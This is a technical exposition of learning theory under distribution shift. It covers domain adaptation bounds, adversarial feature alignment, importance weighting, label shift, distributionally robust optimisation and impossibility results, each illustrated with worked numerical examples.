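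| Representation | Training loss | Estimated distance (maximum 2) | Error rate on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The representation with both a low training loss and a small distance had the lowest error rate, as the theory suggests. (One sentence in the paper reports that the random projection beat the original features, but the table shows the reverse.) The original features, however, are a natural example of the irrelevant change. A distance of 1.796 means that a classifier can tell the two kinds of text apart with an error rate of only about 5%, presumably because their vocabularies differ so much. Half that distance alone is 90 percentage points, but the tagger's error rate was 25.3%.

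The two measurable terms also rank the representations in the wrong order. The training loss plus half the distance is 0.90 for the original features and 0.37 for the random projection, even though the random projection did far worse in practice. The comparison is rough, because the training loss is only a stand-in for an error rate and the theorem covers two labels, while tagging has many. The wrong order is probably due to λ, because a random projection discards information that the task needs. Even the best joint model may therefore be poor, and neither the training loss nor the distance fully measures this.

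The 2006 theorem used the distance over sets that a single model labels positive, but its proof requires the distance over sets on which two models disagree. The 2010 version uses the latter distance.

For the 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the deployment category and other products as training categories. Training categories with a larger estimated distance from clothing led to higher error rates on clothing reviews. The bound's numerical value was useless. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing on a balanced task. The researchers also left out the sampling term, which comes to about 970 percentage points with about 5,000 unlabelled reviews per category and a VC dimension of 1,601.

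The theory was more useful for deciding how to combine data. If some deployment labels are available, the learner can minimise α times the error on them plus 1 − α times the error on the training data, which multiplies the bound's allowance for shift by 1 − α. Ignoring constants, once there are d/A² deployment labels, where A is the sum of the discrepancy, its sampling term and λ, the bound is smallest at α = 1, which means discarding the training data. For values close to those of the reviews (d = 1,601 and A = 0.715), this happens at about 3,130 labels. In the experiments, the α that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low error rates.

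Later work with neural networks confirmed that the guarantees are loose. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds that a developer might be able to compute. On image classification tasks, all of them were vacuous. Sampling terms accounted for much of the excess, particularly where they interacted with the measure of shift. Combining the bounds with PAC-Bayes analysis tightened them greatly but did not resolve the problem of λ.

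### Smaller discrepancies

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the discrepancy beyond right-or-wrong answers, so that it also covers models that predict quantities such as temperature or price. They did this by replacing the probability that two models disagree with the expected loss between their outputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents their result that, when the loss is at most M, this discrepancy is at most M times the L1 distance, also called d₁.

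They also changed the route of the proof. Let h_P be the best model in the class for training and h_Q the best for deployment. Their bound is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + Pr_P[f ≠ h_P] + disc(P, Q) + Pr_P[h_P ≠ h_Q]

Suppose that nothing has shifted, that the best model in the class errs on 10% of cases, and that f is that model. This bound correctly gives 10%. Theorem 2 gives 10% plus a λ of 20 points, or 30%, because it counts the same unavoidable errors three times. Neither bound is always smaller. The newer one can be large when the best deployment model does badly on training inputs, even if another model is nearly optimal on both distributions. It also still depends on deployment labels, through h_Q and its risk.

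Mansour and colleagues used the discrepancy to choose weights for the training examples. In the worked example, counting each case from group A 4/9 times and each case from group B six times makes the weighted training inputs match deployment, so the discrepancy falls to zero. Weights cannot help with group C, which makes up 10% of deployment and none of training. If two models disagree on every case in group C and nowhere else, the discrepancy is at least 10 points whatever the weights. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) obtained more favourable bounds in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* by letting the weights vary from model to model.

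Comparing fewer pairs of models can also shrink the discrepancy. The proof of Theorem 2 uses only one pair, f and h\*, and a developer knows f. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, therefore hold f fixed and take the maximum over the other model alone. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, also hold f fixed but require the other model to have a low training risk, since h\* presumably does.

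These restrictions give limited help in the worked example. Fixing f alone leaves the discrepancy at 50 points, because a rich class still contains a model that disagrees with f on all of group B and none of group A. If we also require the other model's training risk to be no higher than f's own 4.8%, the class can still contain a model that is perfect on group A and wrong on 48% of group B, entirely on cases that f gets right. The discrepancy is then 38 points. It remains large because group B is so rare in training that a model can do badly on it and still have a low training risk. In the red-pixel example the restrictions change nothing, because the XOR rule has a training risk of zero. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that some local discrepancies of this general kind cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation, so algorithms cannot use the bounds that contain them.

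Acuna and colleagues also replaced the underlying distance with f-divergences (the f here is a function, not a model). An f-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio, and the family includes total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They made this change because popular training methods relied on Theorem 2 for their justification but minimised a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the theorem did not cover. Wang and Mao found a mistake in one of the supporting lemmas. According to the lemma, the new discrepancy never exceeds the corresponding f-divergence, but the discrepancy contained an absolute value that can make it larger. The accompanying algorithm had dropped the absolute value, and Wang and Mao proved bounds without it.

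The version for the Kullback–Leibler divergence adds √(2K) and λ to the training risk, where K is at most the divergence of Q from P. In the worked example, K reaches 0.75 if the class is rich, which makes the √(2K) term more than 120 points, compared with 50 for total variation. These theorems do not necessarily give smaller bounds, and their main benefit is that they describe what the algorithms do.

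### Training a network to hide the difference

If a small distance helps, a learner might try to reduce it. Ben-David and colleagues suggested this in 2006, and it became the basis of domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues developed for neural networks about a decade later. One part of the network turns each input into a list of features. A second part predicts the label from the features, using the labelled training data. A third part predicts from the same features whether the input came from training or deployment. The training procedure adjusts the features so that the label predictions improve while the origin predictions get worse. If it succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in training and deployment, so the discrepancy between the two sets of features is zero.

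Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this can increase deployment risk by raising λ. In their counterexample, each input is a number. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A model that answers 1 exactly when the input lies between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either distribution.

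Now suppose we add 1 to every training input and subtract 1 from every deployment input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are indistinguishable. But training inputs above 1/2 have label 1 and those below have label 0, and the reverse is true for deployment inputs. At every point, any model is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its training risk and deployment risk always add up to 100%. This happens because the transformation merges inputs that have different labels. For example, the training input −0.25 has label 1 and the deployment input 1.75 has label 0, but both become 0.75.

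| Model with zero training risk | Discrepancy | λ | Bound | Deployment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval model on the original inputs | 100 points | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Best training model on the aligned features | 0 | 100 points | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the class is all models that answer 1 on a single interval. Theorem 2 holds in both rows, but its bound is vacuous in both. Alignment moved all 100 points from a term that a developer can measure to one that usually isn't measured, so a developer who tracked only the training risk and the distance would have seen a perfect result.

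In the red-pixel example, suppose that half of the photographs in both distributions show cats. A network could learn a feature that ignores the pixel and responds only to the animal. This feature is perfectly aligned, and its deployment risk is zero. The network could instead learn the output of the XOR rule as its feature. Half of the photographs have each value of this feature in both distributions, so it is also perfectly aligned. Its training risk is zero, but its deployment risk is 100%. The training objective has the same value for both features. If 60% of the photographs in both distributions showed cats, only the correct feature would be aligned, because the XOR feature would mark 60% of training photographs and 40% of deployment photographs as cats. Alignment can therefore provide information about the labels, but only with an assumption about how often each label occurs.

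### When the labels occur at different rates

Zhao and colleagues proved that alignment must cause errors when the label rates differ. In the earlier disease example, the share of people who are ill rises from 10% in training to 50% in deployment. If the features have the same distribution in both, a model that uses them must predict illness equally often in both. A model that is perfect in training predicts illness for 10% of people, so in deployment it misses ill people who make up at least 40% of the population. For any model that uses these features, the training and deployment risks add up to at least 40 percentage points.

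The theorem of Zhao and colleagues also covers features that are only partly aligned. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which runs from 0 to 1, and applies when the labels are at least as far apart as the features:

R_P + R_Q ≥ ½ × [ JS(labels) − JS(features) ]²

For the disease and perfectly aligned features, this lower bound is about 7 points, much less than the 40 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not the tightest possible. For their own counterexample, it is zero because half of the labels are 1 in each distribution, but the true sum is 100%, so a bound of zero does not mean that alignment is safe.

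They also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, in which the ten digits occur at different rates. In all four adaptation tasks they plotted, accuracy on the deployment collection rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then declined slowly while training accuracy kept rising. The theorem would lead one to expect this pattern, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the differing digit rates from other effects of training for too long.

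Acuna and colleagues reply that any method of this kind must assume a small λ, explicitly or not, and that other methods can deal with differing label rates. They report that combining their algorithm with such methods improves its accuracy further. Alignment has helped on standard benchmarks. Wang and Mao list results for Office-31, a set of 4,652 images of 31 kinds of object from an online shop, a webcam and a digital camera. Average accuracy in the new setting was 76.1% without adaptation, 82.2% with the original domain-adversarial method and 90.1% with the best of Wang and Mao's own methods. On the harder Office-Home images, the figures were 46.1%, 57.6% and 70.2%.

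These gains show that alignment often matches the right inputs with one another. However, the researchers used deployment labels to measure them, so a developer without such labels cannot tell from these results when alignment has matched the right inputs. Zhao's monograph explains that making the inputs look alike cannot provide label information for regions where the training data had no labels.

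### Replacing λ

Zhao and colleagues also proposed an upper bound without λ. Like Theorem 1, it ends with a term for how often the two labelling rules differ, but it uses a distance that depends on the class instead of total variation. Under covariate shift that last term is zero, whereas λ can still be positive if the class contains no good model. Wang and Mao show that a similar substitution works in all of their bounds.

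When the training and deployment inputs do not overlap, the new term is as arbitrary as the label part was for group C. Zhao and colleagues obtain a value of 1/2 for the counterexample before alignment, but only by extending each rule's formula to inputs where the rule did not apply.

Chen and Xia avoid this with their matched pairs of inputs. Their covariate shift is the average distance that training inputs have to move to turn into the deployment inputs, under the cheapest plan for moving them, apart from a small adjustment that makes the plan unique. Their concept shift is the average difference between the labels at the two ends of each move. The bound is

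R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L₁ × (covariate shift) + L₂ × (concept shift)

where L₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes, and L₂ how fast it can change with the label. This treats the red pixel more sensibly than the discrepancy does. Changing one pixel moves a photograph only a very short distance, so the bound is small for a model whose output changes gradually. The XOR rule reverses its answer over that short distance, which makes its L₁ so large that the bound is at least 100 points.

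The distance between two distributions is hard to estimate from samples when inputs have many dimensions. Even two samples from the same distribution look far apart, and the distance between them shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving it requires about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in two, measuring the distance between the halves, and subtracting that from the distance between the training and deployment samples.

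They tested the method on predicting the temperatures at which enzymes change state, training on 60 enzyme families and treating each of 120 others as a separate deployment distribution. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the measured errors, and concept shift accounted for the failure to generalise. On PACS, a benchmark of objects pictured in different styles, the bounds were much looser but still rose and fell with the error. Estimating concept shift requires labels from deployment, and a team that has them can measure deployment risk directly. The method's practical use is therefore to show how much of a loss in accuracy comes from unfamiliar inputs and how much from changed labels.

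## Bounds when training data cover the deployment inputs

Chen and Xia's bound allows deployment inputs that never occur in training, provided they are close to ones that do. Under covariate shift, a stricter condition lets us calculate deployment risk exactly from training labels. The training data must cover the deployment inputs, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in training. Group B meets this condition, but group C does not.

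### Weighting the training cases

Write p(x) and q(x) for the frequency of an input in training and in deployment. The model's expected loss at x is r_P(x) in both, because the rule linking input to label has not changed. Deployment risk is the sum of q(x) × r_P(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

R_Q(f) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × r_P(x) = E_P[w(x) × ℓ(f(x), y)]

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio. Deployment risk is therefore training risk with each case weighted by its density ratio. In the worked example, the weight is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for group A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for group B, so

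R_Q(f) = 0.9 × 0.44 × 2% + 0.1 × 6 × 30% = 0.8% + 18.0% = 18.8%

Statisticians call this importance weighting. A developer who knows the weights can average the weighted losses over the training sample to get an unbiased estimate of deployment risk. With 100,000 training cases, the standard error of that estimate for f is about 0.3 percentage points.

The same weights can help choose a model. Unlike training risk, weighted risk correctly ranks g, the model that errs on 10% of each group, ahead of f.

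A developer can also discard cases instead of weighting them, which is called rejection sampling. Keeping every case from group B and a random 7.4% of those from group A (0.44/6) leaves about 16,700 of the 100,000 cases, with 40% from group A and 60% from group B, as in deployment. This method keeps only one case in six because the largest weight is 6.

### Two bounds from the density ratio

A developer may know how large the weights can get without knowing which inputs the model gets wrong. If no weight exceeds W, replacing every weight by W gives

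R_Q(f) ≤ W × R_P(f)

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use this inequality to show that covariate shift with bounded weights raises the number of examples required only polynomially in W. In the worked example, the bound is 6 × 4.8% = 28.8%. It is 10 percentage points too high because it also multiplies group A's errors by 6. We cannot improve it without knowing how the errors are divided between the groups, since a model that is perfect on group A and wrong on 48% of group B has the same training risk and a deployment risk of 28.8%.

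The other bound uses the average squared weight instead of the largest weight. The weights average 1 over the training distribution, so we can write the shift term as

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = E_P[(w(x) − 1) × (ℓ − R_P(f))]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the average squares of its two factors:

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ √( χ² × Var_P(ℓ) ), where χ² = E_P[(w(x) − 1)²] = E_P[w(x)²] − 1

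Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. When risk is an error rate, the variance of the loss is R_P(f) × (1 − R_P(f)). In the worked example, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 6² = 3.78, so χ² is 2.78. The shift term is at most 35.6 percentage points, and deployment risk is at most 40.4%.

The chi-squared bound is looser here than the largest-weight bound of 28.8%, but it is tighter when the large weights belong to very few cases. If the rare group grows from 0.1% of training cases to 2% of deployment cases, its weight is 20. The largest-weight bound is then 96%, while the chi-squared bound is about 18%.

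Both bounds fall to zero as training risk falls to zero, whereas the bounds based on total variation and the discrepancy add the same amount however good the model is. But both require the training data to cover the deployment inputs. If even one deployment photograph in a thousand has a yellow pixel and no training photograph does, the largest weight and χ² are both infinite.

### How coverage fails in practice

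Coverage can hold formally when the training data contain almost nothing useful. Suppose that training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and deployment inputs follow one with mean μ and the same variance. Every input is possible under both. The weight is

w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2)

which has no upper limit, so the largest-weight bound is infinite for any μ above zero. The mean squared weight is finite and equals exp(μ²), which is about 2.7, 55 and 8,100 for means that differ by 1, 2 and 3.

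For μ = 3, about 16% of deployment inputs are above 4, but only about 3 in 100,000 training inputs are. Each of those three has a weight of at least 1,800, while the median weight is about 0.01, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the model gets those three right. If a sample happens to contain no inputs above 4, nothing in it shows that they are missing.

A common summary of this loss of information is the effective sample size, n / E_P[w(x)²]. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show why the mean squared weight matters. When the loss is at most 1, the average squared value of a weighted loss is at most the mean squared weight, so the error of the weighted average grows with it. For a finite class with weights of at most W, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

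R_Q(f) ≤ weighted empirical risk + 2W × L / 3n + √( 2 × E_P[w²] × L / n ), where L = ln|H| + ln(1/δ)

For the two groups, a million models, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 3.6 points, and it shrinks as n grows. More training data can therefore reduce uncertainty about deployment risk only when the weights are known.

When the weights are unbounded but their mean square is finite, Cortes and colleagues prove a weaker bound whose allowance shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). The last column below shows its value for a class of VC dimension 3, such as straight lines in a plane, at 95% confidence.

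| Distance between means | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 100,000 cases | Allowance in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 37,000 | 21 points |
| 2 | 55 | 1,800 | 94 points |
| 3 | 8,100 | 12 | 1,146 points |

Better proofs cannot remove the dependence on the mean squared weight, because Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Under mild conditions, the error of the weighted estimate for some model in the class is at least √( χ² / 4n ) with at least a fixed positive probability.

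The effective sample size is only a rough guide to the precision of the estimate for any particular model. In the worked example it is about 26,500, but the estimate for f is as precise as one from about 14,600 labelled deployment cases, because f makes most of its errors in the group with the large weights.

Training on a wide range of inputs and deploying on a narrow one is easier than the reverse. For normal distributions, the mean squared weight is finite only if the ratio of the training standard deviation to the deployment standard deviation is more than about 0.71. Cortes and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional classification task. When the ratio was 0.75, the weighted learner's error fell fairly quickly. When it was 0.3, the error was still near 50% with 5,000 training points.

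Many small shifts are as damaging as a large one, because the mean squared weights of independent features multiply. If 20 features each shift by half a standard deviation, the mean squared weight is about 148. With 100 such features, it is about 72 billion. Some of the shifted features may be irrelevant to the label. Suppose that 1% of training photographs and all deployment photographs have a yellow pixel that is unrelated to the label. Training photographs with the yellow pixel then get a weight of 100 and the rest get 0, so weighting discards 99% of the training photographs.

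*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses this problem by learning a smaller set of features and calculating the weights from those. The weights' estimation error then shrinks faster, because the rate depends on the number of learned features instead of the number of original ones. This improvement requires the learned features to keep the information needed for prediction. A more general bound in the paper adds a term for the information they lose.

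### When weighting is worth its cost

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that weighting training cases by the density ratio is optimal for large samples if the model class doesn't contain the true rule, and that equal weights are optimal if it does. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between the two.

Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that if the class contains the true rule, no other rule has a lower expected loss at any input, so the true rule is the best choice for any mixture of inputs. But a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and weighting shifts its errors towards inputs that are rare in deployment.

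A developer can also correct partly for the shift by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the worked example, taking square roots changes the weights from 0.44 and 6 to 0.67 and 2.45, which amounts to training on 71% group A and 29% group B. The effective sample size rises from 26,500 to about 71,400, but the mixture no longer matches deployment. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, including the severity of the shift, the noise in the labels and how wrong the model class is.

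Developers often cap large weights at an arbitrary value. When Cortes and colleagues capped the largest 1% of weights in their experiment, performance got worse. Grouping weights of similar size and averaging within each group worked better than using the weights unchanged. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from estimation errors.

In most applications, the developer has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. One way is to reuse the classifier that distinguishes training inputs from deployment inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns a group B input an 86% probability of coming from deployment, the odds are 6 to 1, so the input's weight is 6. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the dominant strategy as estimating the ratio directly rather than estimating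 p and q separately and dividing.

Very large density ratios are hard to estimate. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead compare the deployment inputs with a mixture of training and deployment inputs. For an equal mixture, this relative ratio is 2w/(w + 1), where w is the ordinary weight, and it never exceeds 2. They estimate the relative ratio, cut off values too close to the maximum, and convert the result back into an ordinary weight. The cut-off is needed because small errors near the maximum become large errors in the weight. For example, a relative ratio of 1.90 corresponds to a weight of 19, and one of 1.95 to a weight of 39. They prove near-optimal learning rates for regression if the relative ratio is smooth, the weights raised to some power above 2 have a finite average, and the amount of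 unlabelled data grows as a suitable power of the amount of labelled data.

Doubly robust methods combine estimated weights with a preliminary model of the labels, so that one can compensate for errors in the other. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) proves that for parametric models, the excess deployment risk can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the smaller of the training and deployment sample sizes, even if the weights are inaccurate and have no size limit. This result assumes that the model class contains the true rule, the case in which Shimodaira found weights unnecessary for large samples. When it does not, the quality of the weights matters more, and reweighting increases deployment risk in some constructed examples.

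### Weaker conditions than a bounded ratio

The largest weight can be infinite because of a set of inputs that hardly ever occurs. The ε-weight ratio ignores sets whose deployment probability is less than ε:

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all sets of inputs E with Q(E) ≥ ε

Aaronson and colleagues take this definition from a 2012 paper and use it to extend the sample bound of Blumer and colleagues to a new distribution. If some rule in the class is always correct and the number of training examples satisfies

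n ≥ ( C × d / (ε × ρ(ε)) ) × log( 1 / (δ × ε × ρ(ε)) )

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that makes no mistakes on the sample has a deployment risk of at most ε. The proof takes one step. The mistakes of a model whose deployment risk is at least ε form a set E with Q(E) ≥ ε, so its training risk is at least ε × ρ(ε). Enough training examples will expose every model with a training risk that high.

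In the version of the worked example where deployment is 40% group A, 50% group B and 10% group C, the ε-weight ratio ρ is zero for any ε up to 10%, because a model could be wrong on all of group C without making a mistake in training. For ε = 20%, the worst set is all of group C plus a fifth of group B. That set has a probability of 2% in training and 20% in deployment, so ρ is 0.1. A sample large enough to guarantee a training risk below 2% therefore guarantees a deployment risk below 20%, and half of that 20% allows for the model being wrong on all of group C.

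Aaronson and colleagues say their theorem does not cover most of the cases that matter in practice, because deployment often contains inputs that never occurred in training. For example, if every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel and no training photograph does, ρ(ε) is zero for every ε.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure coverage by neighbourhoods instead of individual inputs. Take a ball of radius r around a deployment input. The pair of distributions has transfer exponent γ if, for some constant C > 0 and all such balls (apart from a set of centres with zero probability),

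P(ball) ≥ C × r^γ × Q(ball)

where distances are measured relative to the diameter of the input space. A small γ means that training inputs remain reasonably common near deployment inputs as the balls shrink. Bounded weights give γ = 0. If deployment inputs lie on a flat sheet inside a cube that the training inputs fill evenly, γ is 1, even though individual points on the sheet have zero probability in training and the density ratio does not exist. The discrepancy for linear classifiers is at least 50 points in that case. If part of the deployment distribution lies at a distance from all training inputs, γ is infinite.

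The exponent indicates how many deployment labels the training labels are worth. When the probability of each label changes smoothly with the input, the best achievable excess error is of order

( n_P^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_Q )^(−(β + 1)/d₀)

Here n_P and n_Q are the numbers of training and deployment labels, α measures smoothness, and β measures how rarely inputs fall near the decision boundary. For deployment inputs spread evenly over d dimensions, d₀ is 2 + d/α. With d = 2 and α = 1, and ignoring constant factors, 100,000 training labels are equivalent to 100,000 deployment labels if γ = 0, about 10,000 if γ = 1 and about 300 if γ = 4.

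Kpotufe and Martinet prove a matching lower bound that holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly. More unlabelled data therefore cannot improve the rate. They also give a procedure that requests deployment labels only when they would help and does not require knowing γ in advance.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve by minimising squared error plus a penalty λ on roughness. They assume that the true curve is in the class. If no weight exceeds W, the ordinary unweighted method achieves nearly the best possible rate. For a class with D free parameters and noise variance σ², its excess error on the deployment distribution is of order

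σ² × W × D × log(n) / n

so n examples are worth about n/W, the same number that rejection sampling keeps. The learner has to know only W, which it uses to set λ. As W rises, the best λ falls, because smoothing that does little harm on average in training can do much more harm where training inputs are scarce.

A closely related method sets a fixed limit on the roughness instead of penalising it. Both methods are optimal without covariate shift. Ma and colleagues construct a sequence of problems in which W grows in proportion to n^(2/3). In these problems, the fixed-limit method's error stays above a positive constant, while the penalised method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/9).

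For unbounded weights, they replace W with the mean squared weight V² and cap the weights at √(nV²), which again gives nearly the best possible rate. With 100,000 examples and normal distributions whose means differ by 2, the cap is about 2,300 and affects only 0.2% of deployment inputs. A finite V² does not imply a finite transfer exponent γ, or vice versa. Two normal distributions with the same mean but different variances can have a finite V² and an infinite γ, while the sheet inside the cube has a finite γ but no V².

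### Label shift

Under label shift, the same calculation works with input and label exchanged. The weight of a case is q(y)/p(y), the frequency of its label in deployment divided by that in training. Coverage requires only that every deployment label occurs in training. There are usually far fewer labels than inputs, so the weights are much easier to estimate.

In the earlier disease example, 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. A model that predicts illness whenever a person has a cough misses 20% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In the training data, 10% of people are ill, so the model's training risk is 11%.

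In deployment the developer sees who coughs but not who is ill. Suppose that the model flags 45% of people. If a share s of them is ill, then

0.8 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.45

so s is 50%. The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for ill people and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for healthy people, and the weighted risk is 15%. The numbers 0.8 and 0.1 come from the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each prediction for each true label. With k labels, there are k equations of this kind to solve for k frequencies.

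The equations have a unique solution only if the model's predictions distinguish between the labels. Here, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed 45% changes the estimate of s by 1.4 points. If the model flagged 50% of ill people and 45% of healthy people, the same error would change the estimate by 20 points.

The correction also depends on the change being label shift. The rise in coughs might instead be covariate shift caused by dusty air, which would produce the same unlabelled data but leave the chance that a person with a cough is ill at 47%. In that case 22.5% of people would be ill, not 50%, and the model's deployment risk would be 25%, not 15%.

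### Guarding against every distribution within a set distance

Without deployment data, a developer cannot estimate weights of either kind. The developer can instead use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), specifying a set of possible deployment distributions and choosing the model with the lowest worst-case risk over that set. The set is often a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of the training distribution.

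For a ball of chi-squared radius r, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is also the exact worst case for an error rate. An adversary who can increase the frequency of exactly those cases that the model gets wrong can raise its risk to

R_P(f) + √( r × R_P(f) × (1 − R_P(f)) )

or to 100% if the formula exceeds that. The guarantee for f therefore depends heavily on r:

| Chi-squared radius | Worst-case error rate of f |
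|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 26.2% |
| 2.78 (the actual shift) | 40.4% |
| 10 | 72.4% |
| 19.8 | 100% |

Even with the correct radius, the guarantee is more than twice the true risk of 18.8%, because the ball includes shifts far more harmful than a change in the groups' shares. The guarantee also does not help to choose between f and g, because the worst case rises with training risk for error rates below 50%. At every radius, this kind of DRO therefore ranks such models as ordinary training does, apart from ties at 100%. For a radius of 2.78, g's worst case is 60%, although its deployment risk is 8.8 points lower than f's.

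Group DRO uses a more specific set, which contains all mixtures of known groups, so it minimises the highest group risk. This risk is 30% for f and 10% for g, so group DRO chooses g. The developer has to choose the groups instead of a radius, and rare groups provide little data. In a sample of 1,000 cases, group B supplies only about 100.

A chi-squared ball can change the frequencies of cases that occur in training but cannot introduce new ones. The Wasserstein distance allows new ones. Like Chen and Xia's measure of covariate shift, it is the average distance that cases have to move under the cheapest plan. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance (it is L-Lipschitz), then

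R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L × Wasserstein(P, Q)

The proof pairs each training case with the deployment case it moves to. The losses within a pair differ by at most L times the distance moved, and averaging over all pairs gives the result. For the two normal distributions whose means differ by 3, the Wasserstein distance is 3, although the mean squared weight is 8,100. If L is 0.05, the shift term is at most 15 percentage points. The difficulty is keeping L small. The error on a single case jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite L, which means the bound needs a smoother loss. Even then, L can be very large, as it was for the XOR rule.

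Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use this distance to compare ordinary training with DRO. For ordinary training, their bound on the excess deployment loss contains L times the distance from P to Q, and they give an example showing that this linear dependence cannot be improved. For DRO, the bound contains L times the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball. If Q is 3 units from the ball's centre and the radius is 2, for example, that distance is at most 1. The DRO bound also contains a penalty that grows with the radius, because guarding against more distributions makes the model more conservative. Both bounds also include terms for sampling error and for the difference between the best achievable losses in the two environments.

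### Who chooses the radius

The developer has to choose the radius, and the training sample contains little information about the right value. It shows how much samples from P vary, but the distance from P to Q depends on facts about deployment, such as which hospital buys the model.

Much of the theory sets the radius to account for sampling error rather than distribution shift. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making* describes how Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) made the ball around the sample just large enough to contain the distribution the sample came from. Li and colleagues give the resulting radius as proportional to n^(−1/d) in more than two dimensions, so it shrinks to zero as the sample grows, while the distance from P to Q stays the same. They conclude that most such guarantees make DRO a tool against overfitting rather than against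 a substantial shift.

Recent methods learn the radius from data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains one model to predict the distribution and another to predict the radius, then calibrates the result so that the ball contains the true distribution with the required frequency. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries a range of radii on a purchasing problem and checks how often the guaranteed cost covers the average cost in batches of data. Its search can always find a radius that works, because at radius 1 the ball contains every distribution on the problem's 0-to-1 scale, but the buyer then orders the maximum. Such calibration is informative about deployment only if the calibration data contain shifts similar to the one in deployment.

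Partial knowledge of the shift can help a developer choose between DRO and robust satisficing, which Li and colleagues compare. In robust satisficing, the developer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the method minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. Their theory favours DRO when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. In a stock-planning problem where demand rises by an uncertain amount, satisficing cost less than DRO when early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it eventually cost more than DRO when the planner had overestimated the rise.

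## Theorems showing which assumptions cannot be dropped

Every bound above needs an assumption, such as a small λ, coverage of the deployment inputs, or a limit on how fast the loss can change. Several theorems show that every learner needs assumptions of this kind. Their proofs all construct two problems that look the same to the learner but have opposite answers.

### Two problems with the same training data

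Suppose that a set of inputs U never occurs in training but has probability u in deployment. Take two labelling rules that agree on every input outside U and disagree on every input inside it. The training data look the same under both rules, because they contain nothing from U. Unlabelled deployment inputs also look the same, because the rules affect only the labels. The learner therefore has no way to tell which rule is the true one. Whatever model f it returns, f is right under one rule and wrong under the other on each input in U, so

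R_Q(f) under the first rule + R_Q(f) under the second rule ≥ u

At least one of these risks is u/2 or more. Making random choices does not help the learner, because the inequality holds for every model it might return and therefore for the average.

Group C makes up 10% of deployment and none of training. Without an assumption about group C, no learner can guarantee a deployment risk below 5%. If every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel and no training photograph does, u is 1 and no learner can guarantee a risk below 50%, the same as a coin toss. More training data would not change either figure. Assuming covariate shift does not help either, because both rules are compatible with it.

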